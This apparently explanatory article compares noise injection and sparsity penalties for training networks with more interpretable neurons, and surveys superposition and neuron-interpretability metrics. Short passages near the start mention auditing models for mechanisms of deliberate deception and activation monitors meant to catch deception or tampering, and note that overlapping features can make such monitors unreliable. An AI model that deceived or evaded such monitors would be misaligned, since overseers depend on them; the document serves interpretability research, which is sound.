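# Training neural networks to have more interpretable neurons: noise injection compared with sparsity penalties

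## What makes a neuron hard to interpret, and what can training change?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a computer sets by correcting the function's errors on a large body of examples. People design the network's layout but don't choose what each unit responds to, and this can be hard to determine after training. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. Most of the field's tools examine a trained network, but a smaller line of work changes the training to make the units easier to interpret. Two of its main methods are noise injection, which adds random values during training, and sparsity penalties, which add to the measured error when many units are active.

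### Neurons, layers and the loss

The units are neurons. Each neuron receives a list of numbers, multiplies every one by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant (the bias), and puts the total through a nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, which keeps positive totals and turns negative ones into zero:

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$$

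The output *a* is the neuron's activation. For example, a neuron with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −0.5 has an activation of 1.5 for the input (1, 0) and 0.5 for the input (1, 1). For the input (0, 1), the total is −1.5, which ReLU turns into 0, so the neuron is inactive. Neurons that take the same inputs in parallel form a layer, and their activations become the inputs of the next layer. A layer's activations are the coordinates of a point in activation space, which has one axis per neuron.

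Training adjusts a network to reduce a measure of error called the loss. For a language model, the loss falls as the model gives a higher probability to the word that comes next. After each batch of examples, an optimiser shifts every weight and bias slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. An ordinary loss depends only on the network's predictions, so two networks that make the same predictions have the same loss, even if a person could describe every neuron in one and none in the other.

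### One neuron, several meanings

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a left-facing curve, a dog's snout or legal text. The term is hard to define precisely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) leaned towards defining it as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they conceded that this is slightly circular. They considered "any function of the input" too loose, because it would include arbitrary mixtures such as cat plus car, and "any property a person can understand" too narrow, because a network that predicts protein folding may rely on a chemical structure that nobody has described yet.

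A monosemantic neuron responds to one feature, and a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones. The standard example of a polysemantic neuron is 4e:55 in the image classifier InceptionV1. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports that it fires on cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images generated to excite it showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no shared element to explain all three. Cammarata has since reinterpreted the neuron as a detector of pointed objects, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

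Neurons with several meanings also make the connections between them hard to interpret. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which nobody can consider one at a time.

People want readable neurons mainly to audit, edit and monitor models. An auditor who knew that each neuron stood for one feature could list the features by listing the neurons. That would help to show that a model contains no mechanism for deliberate deception, for example, and it might reveal problems nobody had thought to look for. Elhage and colleagues therefore treat the ability to enumerate features as a safety question. For editing, Bricken and colleagues want units whose values one can change with predictable effects on behaviour. Monitoring means watching for particular features while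 a model is in use. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a commentary from October 2026, compares this to a constant brain scan that would catch deception or tampering as it happens.

Overlap between unrelated features can make even a crude monitor unreliable. Suppose an engineer flags any input whose activations resemble those of known deceptive examples. Overlap can make an input's activations resemble those of the examples even when the input has nothing in common with them.

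Readable neurons would not solve every problem of interpretation. According to Hindustan Times, Google DeepMind researcher Neel Nanda worries that it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does, because a neuron with a harmless meaning could still contribute to a harmful plan when combined with others.

### Superposition

The best-known explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. A layer is in superposition when it represents more features than it has neurons, by giving the features overlapping directions in activation space. A feature's direction is the pattern of activations it produces across the layer's neurons. Part of the argument, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes, is that a layer with more features than neurons cannot have one neuron per feature, so its neurons have to respond to several.

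That leaves the question of why a network would represent so many features in the first place. Elhage and colleagues studied this in very small networks that compress a list of *n* features into *m* numbers, with *m* smaller than *n*, and then try to restore the list:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

Their smallest case has two features and a single number to store them in. One solution keeps the first feature and drops the second. Another stores the difference, *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, and reads the first feature from the positive side and the second from the negative side. If only the first feature is present, with strength 0.8, then *h* is 0.8 and ReLU restores the pair (0.8, 0). If only the second is present, with strength 0.6, then *h* is −0.6 and the network restores (0, 0.6). The scheme fails when both are present, because *h* is then 0.2 and the output is (0.2, 0) instead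 of (0.8, 0.6).

The scheme works better when features are rare, because it fails only when both are present. If each feature is present in one input out of ten, independently of the other, both are present in one input out of a hundred. Sharing therefore fails on one input out of a hundred, whereas a network that dropped the second feature would get it wrong on one out of ten. If both features are always present, sharing fails every time, and it is better to store one of them properly. The scheme also needs ReLU, which removes the incorrect negative value (−0.8 for the absent feature in the first example) that a purely linear network would pass on.

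The general case is a balance between two terms. For a linear network Elhage and colleagues give the loss as roughly

$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\,(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_j\cdot W_i)^2$$

where *W*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i* and *I*ᵢ is its importance to the task. The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features. The second, interference, grows as their directions overlap, and in a linear network it always outweighs the gain from squeezing in an extra feature. With ReLU, interference costs nothing when one feature is active and the other points away from it, and a negative bias can absorb small overlaps of the harmful kind. There is also plenty of room. A space of *m* dimensions holds only *m* directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with *m*.

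Elhage and colleagues gave a network five features of differing importance and two dimensions to represent them. When the features were always present, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two opposed pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes the same progression when all features matter equally. Directions can stay at right angles as long as the represented features do not outnumber the dimensions. Beyond that, they must overlap, at first with some features still missing and eventually with all features represented.

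These are toy networks on synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how much would carry over to real ones. The early evidence from a real network was a circuit that Olah and colleagues found in InceptionV1. One layer has a clean car detector, which responds to wheels below and windows above, and the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. They interpreted this as superposition. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that he and Olah misread the circuit.

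### Why individual neurons could mean anything at all

If features are directions, there is no reason for any of them to line up with a single neuron in a purely linear layer. Suppose one neuron carries "cat" and a second carries "car". We can rotate the two by 45 degrees, so that the first neuron carries (cat − car)/√2 and the second (cat + car)/√2, and change the next layer's weights to undo the rotation. The network's output is the same for every input, but each neuron now mixes the two features.

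A nonlinearity applied to each neuron separately removes this freedom. If the rotated layer receives a car and no cat, the totals are −0.71 and 0.71, and ReLU sets the first to zero. When the next layer reverses the rotation, it recovers 0.5 for cat and 0.5 for car instead of 0 and 1. A layout with one feature per neuron avoids this error, so the neuron axes are now special. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis, and they usually keep the word "neuron" for layers that have one. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers have a privileged basis. The residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to, does not. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) see little reason to expect its features to line up with single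 coordinates.

Special axes make monosemantic neurons possible but don't guarantee them. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with ten features and five ReLU neurons. When each feature was present in at least half of the inputs, all five neurons were monosemantic. At somewhat lower frequencies, three neurons stayed monosemantic while the other two shared three features in a kind of binary code. Once the frequency fell to between 5% and 8%, every neuron was polysemantic. In a larger network, which had to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons, monosemantic and polysemantic neurons coexisted over a middle range of frequencies, and the neurons for the most important features tended to stay monosemantic. Many neurons in this network had a large weight for one main feature and small weights for a few minor ones, so they would appear monosemantic to anyone who looked only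 at their strongest activations.

A sparsity penalty can also distinguish the neuron axes from other directions. The most common is the L1 penalty, a constant times the sum of the absolute values of the activations. The activations (1, 0) have a sum of 1. Rotated by 45 degrees, they become (0.71, 0.71), which has the same length but a sum of 1.41, so the penalty is larger when the activation is spread across both neurons. Gaussian noise of equal strength on every neuron does not distinguish the neuron axes, because its distribution is the same after any rotation. If it makes single neurons easier to interpret, the effect must come through the nonlinearity or another part of the network that treats the neuron axes differently from other directions.

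### Where training can intervene

Training repeatedly feeds examples into the network, computes the activations layer by layer, compares the output with the correct answer, and adjusts the weights. To get different neurons, a researcher can do any of the following.

- Add noise to the inputs, for instance to the pixels of an image.
- Add noise to the labels, the correct answers against which the loss compares the output.
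- Add noise to the activations between layers. Dropout belongs here: it sets a random subset of activations to zero at each training step.
- Add a term to the loss, such as the L1 penalty.
- Replace the activation function. A top-k activation keeps the *k* largest activations in a layer and sets the others to zero, so sparsity no longer depends on a penalty.
- Constrain the weights, so that most connections are exactly zero and each neuron reads from only a few others.
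- Change the initialisation, the random weights from which training starts. Different starts can end in different solutions.

In this literature, "sparse" can describe either features or activations. Sparse features are rare in the data, which makes superposition worthwhile. Researchers impose sparse activations, with few neurons active on any one input, in the hope of removing superposition. Elhage and colleagues found this easy in their toy networks, where an L1 penalty on the hidden activations removed superposition, roughly by eliminating the features below some level of importance. The penalty also raised the loss, and they expected a large drop in performance in real models with a fixed number of neurons.

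The main alternative leaves the model unchanged. Researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to approximate the finished model's activations as sums of a few features from a long list. Its loss combines the reconstruction error with an L1 penalty on its own hidden units. Bricken and colleagues used this method to describe the activations of a 512-neuron layer with 4,096 features. The model still computes with its original neurons.

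Bricken and colleagues chose this route after trying to train sparse models and finding that neurons could stay polysemantic even without superposition. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, judged that engineering monosemantic models had proven difficult and might be impractical without orders of magnitude more computing power. Working on the neurons themselves has since gained some support from a 2026 conference paper by Arora, Wu and colleagues, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. It found that the MLP neurons of ordinary language models are as sparse a set of units for tracing a computation as the features of a sparse autoencoder.

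## How is the interpretability of a neuron measured?

One way to measure a neuron's interpretability is to look at the inputs that activate it most strongly and judge whether they have something in common. This works for a handful of neurons, but a layer can have thousands, and two people can disagree about the same one. Researchers have therefore devised scores that they can compute for every neuron in a network. Most of these scores use the neuron's activations on a large set of inputs, and they differ in what they compare those activations with.

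### Labelled concepts and classes

The simplest measure compares a neuron's activity with labels that people have already attached to the data. Network Dissection (Bau et al., 2017) finds the labelled visual concept that overlaps most with the neuron's activity. For example, suppose a neuron is active on 100 image regions, 120 regions are labelled "wheel", and 80 regions are in both groups. The two groups cover 140 regions in total, so the overlap is 80/140, or 0.57.

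A high overlap gives the neuron a meaning people can name. A low overlap is harder to interpret, because the neuron's meaning might be missing from the list. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) compared a list of text labels with the neurons that help the image classifier ResNet50v2 recognise oxen. Some neurons matched none of the labels but still had a recognisable meaning. The images that activated them showed that one responded to palm trees, one to watermarks and one to Indian people, all of which often appear in the dataset's pictures of oxen.

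Class selectivity compares a neuron's average activation on its preferred class with its average on the other classes. It measures how well the neuron separates the classes, which is not quite the same as whether the neuron has one meaning. A neuron that responds to fur has one meaning but low selectivity, because it is active on dozens of animal classes. A neuron that responds to horns and palm trees could be highly selective for oxen despite having two meanings.

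Averages also hide how activations vary within a class. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compare whole distributions instead. For *k* classes, their separability score is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

where *f*ᵢ is the distribution of the neuron's activations on class *i*, *M* is the average of the *k* distributions, and *H* is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. The score is 0 if the neuron behaves identically on every class and 1 if the distributions do not overlap. On a set of texts in 14 topic classes, the neurons of the language model Gemma-2-2B had an average score of 0.405. The features of two sparse autoencoders trained on the same model averaged 0.621 and 0.680.

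However, a neuron with an activation of about 1 for sport, 2 for business and 3 for science would get a perfect score even though it is active for all three. Fereidouni and colleagues accept this because they think such a neuron may still count as monosemantic, although it would not under the usual definition.

### Tests with people

Interpretability is about what people can understand, so some researchers measure it by testing people. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) describes a large experiment of this kind by Zimmermann and colleagues. For each neuron, participants saw nine images that activated it very strongly and nine that barely activated it, then chose which of two new images would activate it strongly. The neuron's score was the share of participants who chose correctly. The experiment cost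 $12,000, so few groups could repeat it for every network they train.

The task tests whether people can predict which images activate a neuron, and they may be able to do so even when the neuron responds to several concepts. If the nine images show cats and cars, a participant will probably choose a new picture of a cat over one of a lake.

Klindt and colleagues also built an automated version, which chooses the new image that looks most like any of the nine. They measured how well its choices agreed with people's using the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. The AUROC was 0.71 in the early layers of a ResNet50 but lower in later layers, where neurons tend to respond to objects rather than colours and textures.

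Intruder tasks come closer to testing whether a neuron has a single meaning. Participants see several examples that activate one neuron, plus one from elsewhere, and try to pick out the one that doesn't belong. A picture of a car is easy to spot among pictures of cats, but not if the neuron's own examples include both cats and cars.

### Descriptions written by a language model

Researchers have largely automated this measurement for language models. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trace the standard method to Bills and colleagues (2023). A language model reads passages that activate a neuron and writes a description, such as "legal text". A model then uses only this description to predict the neuron's activations across a set of passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and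 actual activations.

Predicting every activation takes a lot of compute, so Paulo and colleagues introduced two tests in 2024 that take less. In detection, a language model picks out the passages that contain an activating token (a word or part of a word). In fuzzing, each passage has certain tokens marked, and the language model decides whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the neuron.

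A good score on any of these tests shows that the neuron can be described, but the description may have more than one part. A neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars could score well with the description "cat faces or the fronts of cars", even though it has two meanings. A scoring method that allows only one concept per description avoids this problem, but someone must decide what counts as one concept.

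Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, run the test in the opposite direction by having a language model write 40 passages that fit a description and 40 that do not. The description passes if the neuron's average activation is significantly higher on the passages that fit. A description could pass while covering only one of the neuron's meanings, so they also measure how much of the neuron's range of activations a set of descriptions can explain.

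### Similarity between the strongest examples

Another approach measures how similar a neuron's top examples are to one another, without naming what they have in common. This requires an embedding model, which turns each image into a vector so that images with similar content get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles.

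Dreyer and colleagues developed a set of scores of this type as part of SemanticLens, their method for searching and auditing the contents of a network. They collect the images that activate a neuron most strongly (30 in most of their experiments) and crop each to the part that contributed to the activation. An embedding model, by default one called DINOv2, then converts the crops into vectors *v*₁ to *v*ₙ. Clarity is the average cosine similarity over all pairs:

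$$I_{\text{clarity}} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j\neq i}\cos(v_i, v_j)$$

Suppose a neuron's top four images show two cats and two cars, and the cosine similarity is 0.9 between images of the same kind and 0.2 between a cat and a car. Two of the six pairs are of the same kind and four are mixed, so clarity is (2 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.2)/6, or about 0.43. If all four images showed cats, clarity would be 0.9.

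A low clarity could mean that the neuron has two distinct themes, one loose theme or no theme at all. To help distinguish these, Dreyer and colleagues sort the examples into *h* groups with a standard clustering method, add up the vectors in each group to get *s*₁ to *s*ₕ, and calculate the clarity of these sums:

$$I_{\text{poly}} = 1 - I_{\text{clarity}}(s_1, \dots, s_h)$$

They use two groups throughout, which reduces the polysemanticity score to 1 − cos(*s*₁, *s*₂). In the example, one group contains the cats and the other contains the cars. If every image vector has length 1, each sum has a squared length of 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 3.8. The dot product of the two sums is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, so their cosine similarity is 0.8/3.8 = 0.21 and the polysemanticity score is 0.79.

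Here are the same calculations for some other sets of four images, split into two pairs:

| Top four images | Clarity | Polysemanticity |
|---|---|---|
| Four cats (0.9 between every pair) | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Two cats and two cars | 0.43 | 0.79 |
| One loose theme (0.43 between every pair) | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| No theme (0.2 between every pair) | 0.20 | 0.67 |

The second and third sets have the same clarity, so only the polysemanticity score distinguishes them. The last set has a fairly high polysemanticity score even though it doesn't have two meanings, so it helps to look at both scores.

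Redundancy applies to a whole layer. Each neuron *k* gets a single vector *ϑ*ₖ, the average of its examples' vectors, and the score averages every neuron's similarity to its closest match among the *m* neurons:

$$I_{\text{red}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\max_{j\neq k}\cos(\vartheta_k, \vartheta_j)$$

If two neurons have a similarity of 0.95 and a third has a similarity of 0.3 to both, redundancy is (0.95 + 0.95 + 0.3)/3, or 0.73. Even when redundancy is high, the network may need every neuron. Dreyer and colleagues give the example of zebra stripes and boarfish stripes, which look alike but may need to be told apart by a classifier.

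### Do people agree with these scores?

Dreyer and colleagues tested three of the scores on more than 218 participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk for tasks of about 15 minutes. They tested redundancy only indirectly, through the similarity between neurons, from which it is derived.

- For similarity, participants saw three groups of ten images. Two groups came from one neuron and the third from another, and participants had to find the odd one out and rate how similar it was to the others.
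- For clarity, they chose the clearer of two groups of images and rated how easy it was to see a common theme in a single group.
- For polysemanticity, they looked at 20 images from one neuron and said whether they saw one theme, two, three or more, or none.

The computed scores correlated with people's judgements at above 0.74. The polysemanticity score matched the number of themes people saw better than the clarity score did, which supports having a separate score for polysemanticity. People found the odd group in 85.6% of cases, whereas comparing the groups' embedding vectors gave the right answer in over 97%. Dreyer and colleagues note that Mechanical Turk workers have a reason to hurry, so this is not a fair test of how well a careful person could do.

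The researchers also discarded results that looked like guesswork, keeping 59 of 108 for similarity, 74 of 90 for clarity and 85 of 108 for polysemanticity, or 218 of 306 in all. Removing careless answers is reasonable, but for similarity they also removed participants whose confidence did not fall as the groups became more alike, which could have raised the correlation somewhat. All the neurons came from the second-to-last layers of ResNet image classifiers, so the study is good evidence for using the scores there but weaker evidence for using them on early layers, transformers or language models.

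Clarity scores also depend on the embedding model. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) reports that the average cosine similarity between pairs of images was 0.52 in CLIP but only 0.07 in DINOv3. A clarity of 0.43 would therefore be below the average for arbitrary images in CLIP but far above it in DINOv3. Scores from different embedding models are not comparable without correcting for this difference.

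Clarity also depends on how the embedding model measures similarity. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that clarity is low for abstract concepts whose examples look unrelated at first. If Cammarata is right that the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cats and cars detects pointed objects, the neuron has one meaning, but its clarity could still be low if the embedding model groups images by object.

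### Weak activations, sparse activations and dead neurons

Scores based on a neuron's top examples, the inputs that activate it most strongly, cover a small part of what the neuron does. If a neuron is active on 2,500 of 50,000 images, its top 30 are about 1% of the images that activate it. The other 99% could show something else, as they would for many neurons in Elhage and colleagues' toy networks.

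Some evidence suggests that real networks have the same problem. When Klindt and colleagues repeated their automated test with new images that activated a neuron less strongly, the predictions became less accurate. Weak activations may matter less to the network's output than strong ones, but they are more common. A penalty that removes them could make a neuron more interpretable without changing its top examples.

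One remedy is to score a description on the whole dataset. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) used such a score, along with two based on top examples, to compare 12 ways of representing the activations in one layer of DINOv2. The three scores often ranked the methods differently. Semi-NMF, which rewrites the activations as combinations of learned components, came first when a panel of AI judges looked at the top examples. It came fifth for the similarity of those examples, and seventh for how well a single concept predicted activations on the whole dataset. Principal component analysis, another way of finding new directions, beat the original neurons according to the judges and the whole-dataset test, but lost to them on similarity. Two studies that each reported a different one of these scores could therefore reach opposite conclusions. *DUNE* describes all three as proxies that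 may not fully capture whether a unit represents one concept.

Activation sparsity is a more distant proxy for interpretability. It is easy to calculate, for instance as the share of inputs on which a neuron is inactive, but it does not measure whether the inputs that activate the neuron have anything in common. A neuron that is active on one image in a hundred could respond to cats half the time and cars the other half, while a neuron that responds only to blue sky might be active on a third of all holiday photographs.

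Fereidouni and colleagues found considerable overlap between the features most active on different parts of speech, even when the features were very sparse. They took the 80 neurons in Gemma-2-2B with the highest average activation for each of four parts of speech, and about 38% of these neurons were common to all four. For a sparse autoencoder with roughly 16,000 features, of which about 116 are active at a time, the figure was about 18%. A shared feature doesn't necessarily have several meanings, since a feature for legal text would be active on both nouns and verbs. But the result shows that features can fail to match a researcher's categories even when few are active at a time.

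Sparsity penalties can also leave neurons dead, which complicates comparisons. Dreyer and colleagues reasonably exclude dead neurons when they compare training methods, because a neuron that contributes nothing has no meaning to score. But this can raise the average score without any neuron becoming clearer. Suppose five neurons in a layer have a clarity of 0.6 and the other five have a clarity of 0.2, so the average is 0.4. If a penalty leaves the five unclear neurons dead, the average over the rest is 0.6. A fair comparison needs the number of dead neurons as well as the average score, and ideally the number of clear neurons in each network.

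### What would an untrained network score?

An interpretability score means little without a null model, a comparison case with nothing of interest to find. For a trained network, the natural choice is the same network with random weights. If the random network's units get a similar score, the trained network's score is not evidence that training produced meaningful units.

Heap and colleagues made this comparison with sparse autoencoders. They replaced the weights of the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers of the same average size and spread. They trained sparse autoencoders on the original and random versions, then used a large language model to describe 100 features from each autoencoder and to do the fuzzing test. The original and random versions had similar scores in many settings. Their scores overlapped across the layers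 of the largest model but differed more clearly in the smallest models. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that automated scores distinguished trained from random networks, but their model had only one layer.

A random network can have features that are easy to describe, partly because random weights still turn the same token into a similar pattern of activations each time it appears. A sparse autoencoder can find this pattern, and a description such as "the word *the*" is easy to write and test. When Heap and colleagues removed this regularity by giving each occurrence of a token a new random vector, scores fell almost to chance.

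They did find a difference that the usual scores had missed, in the entropy of the tokens that activated each feature. This entropy is low if a feature is active on only one or two different tokens. It rose in later layers of the trained models, as one would expect if features became more abstract, but stayed low in the random models. Entropy does not measure abstraction directly, but it can be used to detect when a high score comes mostly from features for single words.

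These results concern sparse autoencoder features, and scores for individual neurons may behave differently. A study of noise or sparsity penalties can test whether its own score distinguishes trained networks from random ones by including a random network of the same design. It also needs a network trained without the noise or penalty, to separate the effect of the intervention from the effect of training.

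### Two scores from 2026

Because of the trouble with embedding models, Filus and Pokuciński proposed a score that does without one. They represent each image by the set of sparse autoencoder features that are active on it, counting a feature as active if it exceeds its average activation in the training data. The similarity between images with sets *A* and *B* is the share of features they have in common:

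$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

A feature's activation coherence is the average similarity between pairs of images that activate it. The similarity of two images is the number of features they both activate divided by the number that at least one of them activates. If one image activates features 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another activates 1, 2, 3 and 5, they share three features out of five, so their similarity is 0.6. The idea is that things with one meaning tend to appear in the same context. Images that activate a feature for bird wings should often activate features for beaks and feathers too, whereas the images that activate a feature for both islands and musical instruments would have little else in common.

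For autoencoders trained on DINOv3, this score had a correlation above 0.75 with an embedding-based score in 16 of 18 configurations. The score depends on the other features being reasonably good, since a feature that responds to both cats and cars would look coherent if cats and cars also shared their other active features. Applying it to ordinary neurons would also require some care, because if half of a layer's neurons are active on any image, two unrelated images will share about a third of their active neurons by chance.

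Vocabulary kurtosis, which Avrahamy and colleagues proposed, needs no input data. When a neuron in a language model is active, it makes some tokens more likely to come next and others less likely. Multiplying the neuron's output weights *w* by the matrix *U* that the model uses to score tokens gives one number per token, *z* = *wU*. The kurtosis of these numbers is

$$\mathrm{Kurt}(z) = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{t=1}^{V}\left(\frac{z_t-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4$$

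where *V* is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of *z*. For a normal distribution, kurtosis is 3. It is much higher when a few values are extreme and the rest are close to the mean. A neuron that promoted 10 tokens out of 10,000 equally and left the others alone would have a kurtosis of about 998.

Avrahamy and colleagues tested the score on neurons that earlier work had identified as promoting a single concept. The median of these neurons had a higher kurtosis than 90% of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95% in OLMo-7B. In a related model, OLMo-2, kurtosis rose sharply early in training, which suggests that it reflects something the model learned. But the formula does not depend on what the tokens mean. Ten names of fruit and ten unrelated words would both give a kurtosis of 998. The score therefore measures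 how few tokens a neuron affects, and it is related to meaning only because trained networks tend to group similar tokens together.

### Training against a score

All of these scores become less reliable if researchers train a network to improve them. The scores rely on patterns that usually accompany a clear meaning in networks that weren't trained to produce those patterns. An optimiser changes the weights in whatever way raises the score, whether or not the neurons become easier to understand.

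Avrahamy and colleagues used kurtosis to split neurons into more interpretable parts. Their method rotates a neuron's weight vector towards directions with higher kurtosis. They added a penalty for moving too far from the original neuron, because the search could otherwise end at directions that had little to do with it. They also had to exclude "glitch tokens", rare tokens that the model has barely learned and whose vectors have extreme lengths. The search tended to move towards these tokens because they could produce a very high kurtosis without representing any concept.

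A loss term that rewarded clarity could go wrong in similar ways. A neuron could respond most strongly to 30 nearly identical photographs but still have a mixture of meanings at lower activations, which only a test that included weaker activations would detect. Many neurons could also copy one clear neuron, which would raise average clarity but reduce the variety of features in the layer. This copying would show up as higher redundancy.

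Noise and L1 penalties do not optimise clarity directly, so a rise in clarity after using them is better evidence of interpretability than a rise after training on clarity itself. But researchers who try many penalty strengths and report the one with the best score are still optimising the score, though less directly. Dreyer and colleagues recommend their scores for choosing between training settings, and used them to compare networks trained with dropout and with L1 penalties. Settings chosen this way should then be checked with something that wasn't used to choose them, such as a different embedding model, predictions over the full range of activations, or people looking at the neurons.

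## How interpretable are neurons trained with no intervention?

An intervention in training has to make neurons more interpretable than ordinary training does, and in 2023 ordinary neurons seemed barely interpretable. Cammarata recalls that the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer language model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. In an October 2026 essay for Goodfire, the interpretability company where he works, he argues that the field drew the wrong conclusion from its early evidence, including the cat and car neuron he had helped make famous. He presents this as a working hypothesis, but if it holds, noise and sparsity penalties have much less to fix than it seemed in 2023.

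### Why would unrelated things share a neuron?

Cammarata now thinks that the cat and car neuron in InceptionV1 responds to a V-shaped outline, which a cat's face shares with the front of a car. The neuron also responds to fox faces, V-shaped flames and pool tables, while rounded shapes lower its activation. The response to pool tables supports this interpretation, because a neuron that detected cats and cars separately would have no obvious reason to respond to them.

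The V shape may not fully describe what the neuron detects. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. Researchers could test this by showing the network many kinds of object with the same outline. If the neuron responded much more strongly to cats than to the other objects, "V shape" would be only part of the description.

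Cammarata attributes most other cases of apparent polysemanticity to recursive generalisation, in which a neuron learns to detect one thing early in training and then extends to related things. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the neuron after training could easily conclude that it had two unrelated meanings.

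Under superposition, features share a neuron because they rarely occur together, whereas under recursive generalisation they share one because the network treats them as similar. The newsletter thezvi reprints an example from the essay of a similarity that was hard to see. A neuron in a large language model fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali text and on web addresses containing Base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, but he found "pr" again when he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali.

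A sceptic could reply that people can connect almost any two things given enough steps in between. Watching a neuron during training partly answers this. If "do it yourself" grew out of "iy", copies of the model saved during training should show the "diy" stage, whereas superposition could add an unrelated meaning with no intermediate stage. Cammarata says the pattern holds everywhere he has looked, but a fair test would also need neurons that somebody else chose.

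He also disputes the InceptionV1 circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread over several dog neurons. If the network were storing the car feature there, later neurons would have to combine the dog neurons' activations to recover it. He found none that did, and he knows of no other published circuit that shows the same thing.

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) gives evidence against him from the same model. It used sparse autoencoders to split some of the model's polysemantic neurons into cleaner features. This doesn't show that the neurons were arbitrary mixtures, since an autoencoder might also split a V-shape detector into a cat part and a car part. But if the parts are easier to understand than the whole, there was still room for a change in training to make the neurons more interpretable.

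The effect of a sparsity penalty on a neuron's extra meanings depends on their cause. In Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, a penalty removed superposition by making the network give up its less important features. Applied to a neuron with offshoots, it might trim the offshoots, and the network would lose whatever it had gained by generalising. Cammarata thinks network size matters less than either explanation suggests, because a smaller network has broader neurons (one for all cars, say) and a larger one has a neuron for each of many specific cars. He concedes that almost no neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but he attributes this to the architecture and says ordinary design improvements raised the share of interpretable neurons to 99–100%.

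### The audits of language models

From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of its neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

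The unit here is the pole, which inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, defines as each sign of a neuron's activation. A ReLU neuron has only one pole in practice, because its activation is never negative. Many recent language models, including Qwen, use neurons that compute two totals from their inputs, a gate *g* and a second total *u*, and multiply them:

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g)\cdot u, \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(g) = \frac{g}{1+e^{-g}}$$

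SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. If *g* is 3, SiLU gives about 2.86, so the activation is 5.7 when *u* is 2 and −5.7 when *u* is −2. If *g* is −3, SiLU gives only −0.14, so the activation is close to zero for both values of *u*. The neuron can therefore have strongly positive or strongly negative activations, and the two may have different causes.

Counting poles makes the result look better than counting neurons would. If a neuron activates positively on legal text and negatively on recipes, the audit would record two poles with one meaning each, although the neuron is polysemantic under the usual definition. This may be a sensible way to study such a neuron, since the sign of the activation distinguishes the two cases, but the 90% is not the share of neurons with one meaning.

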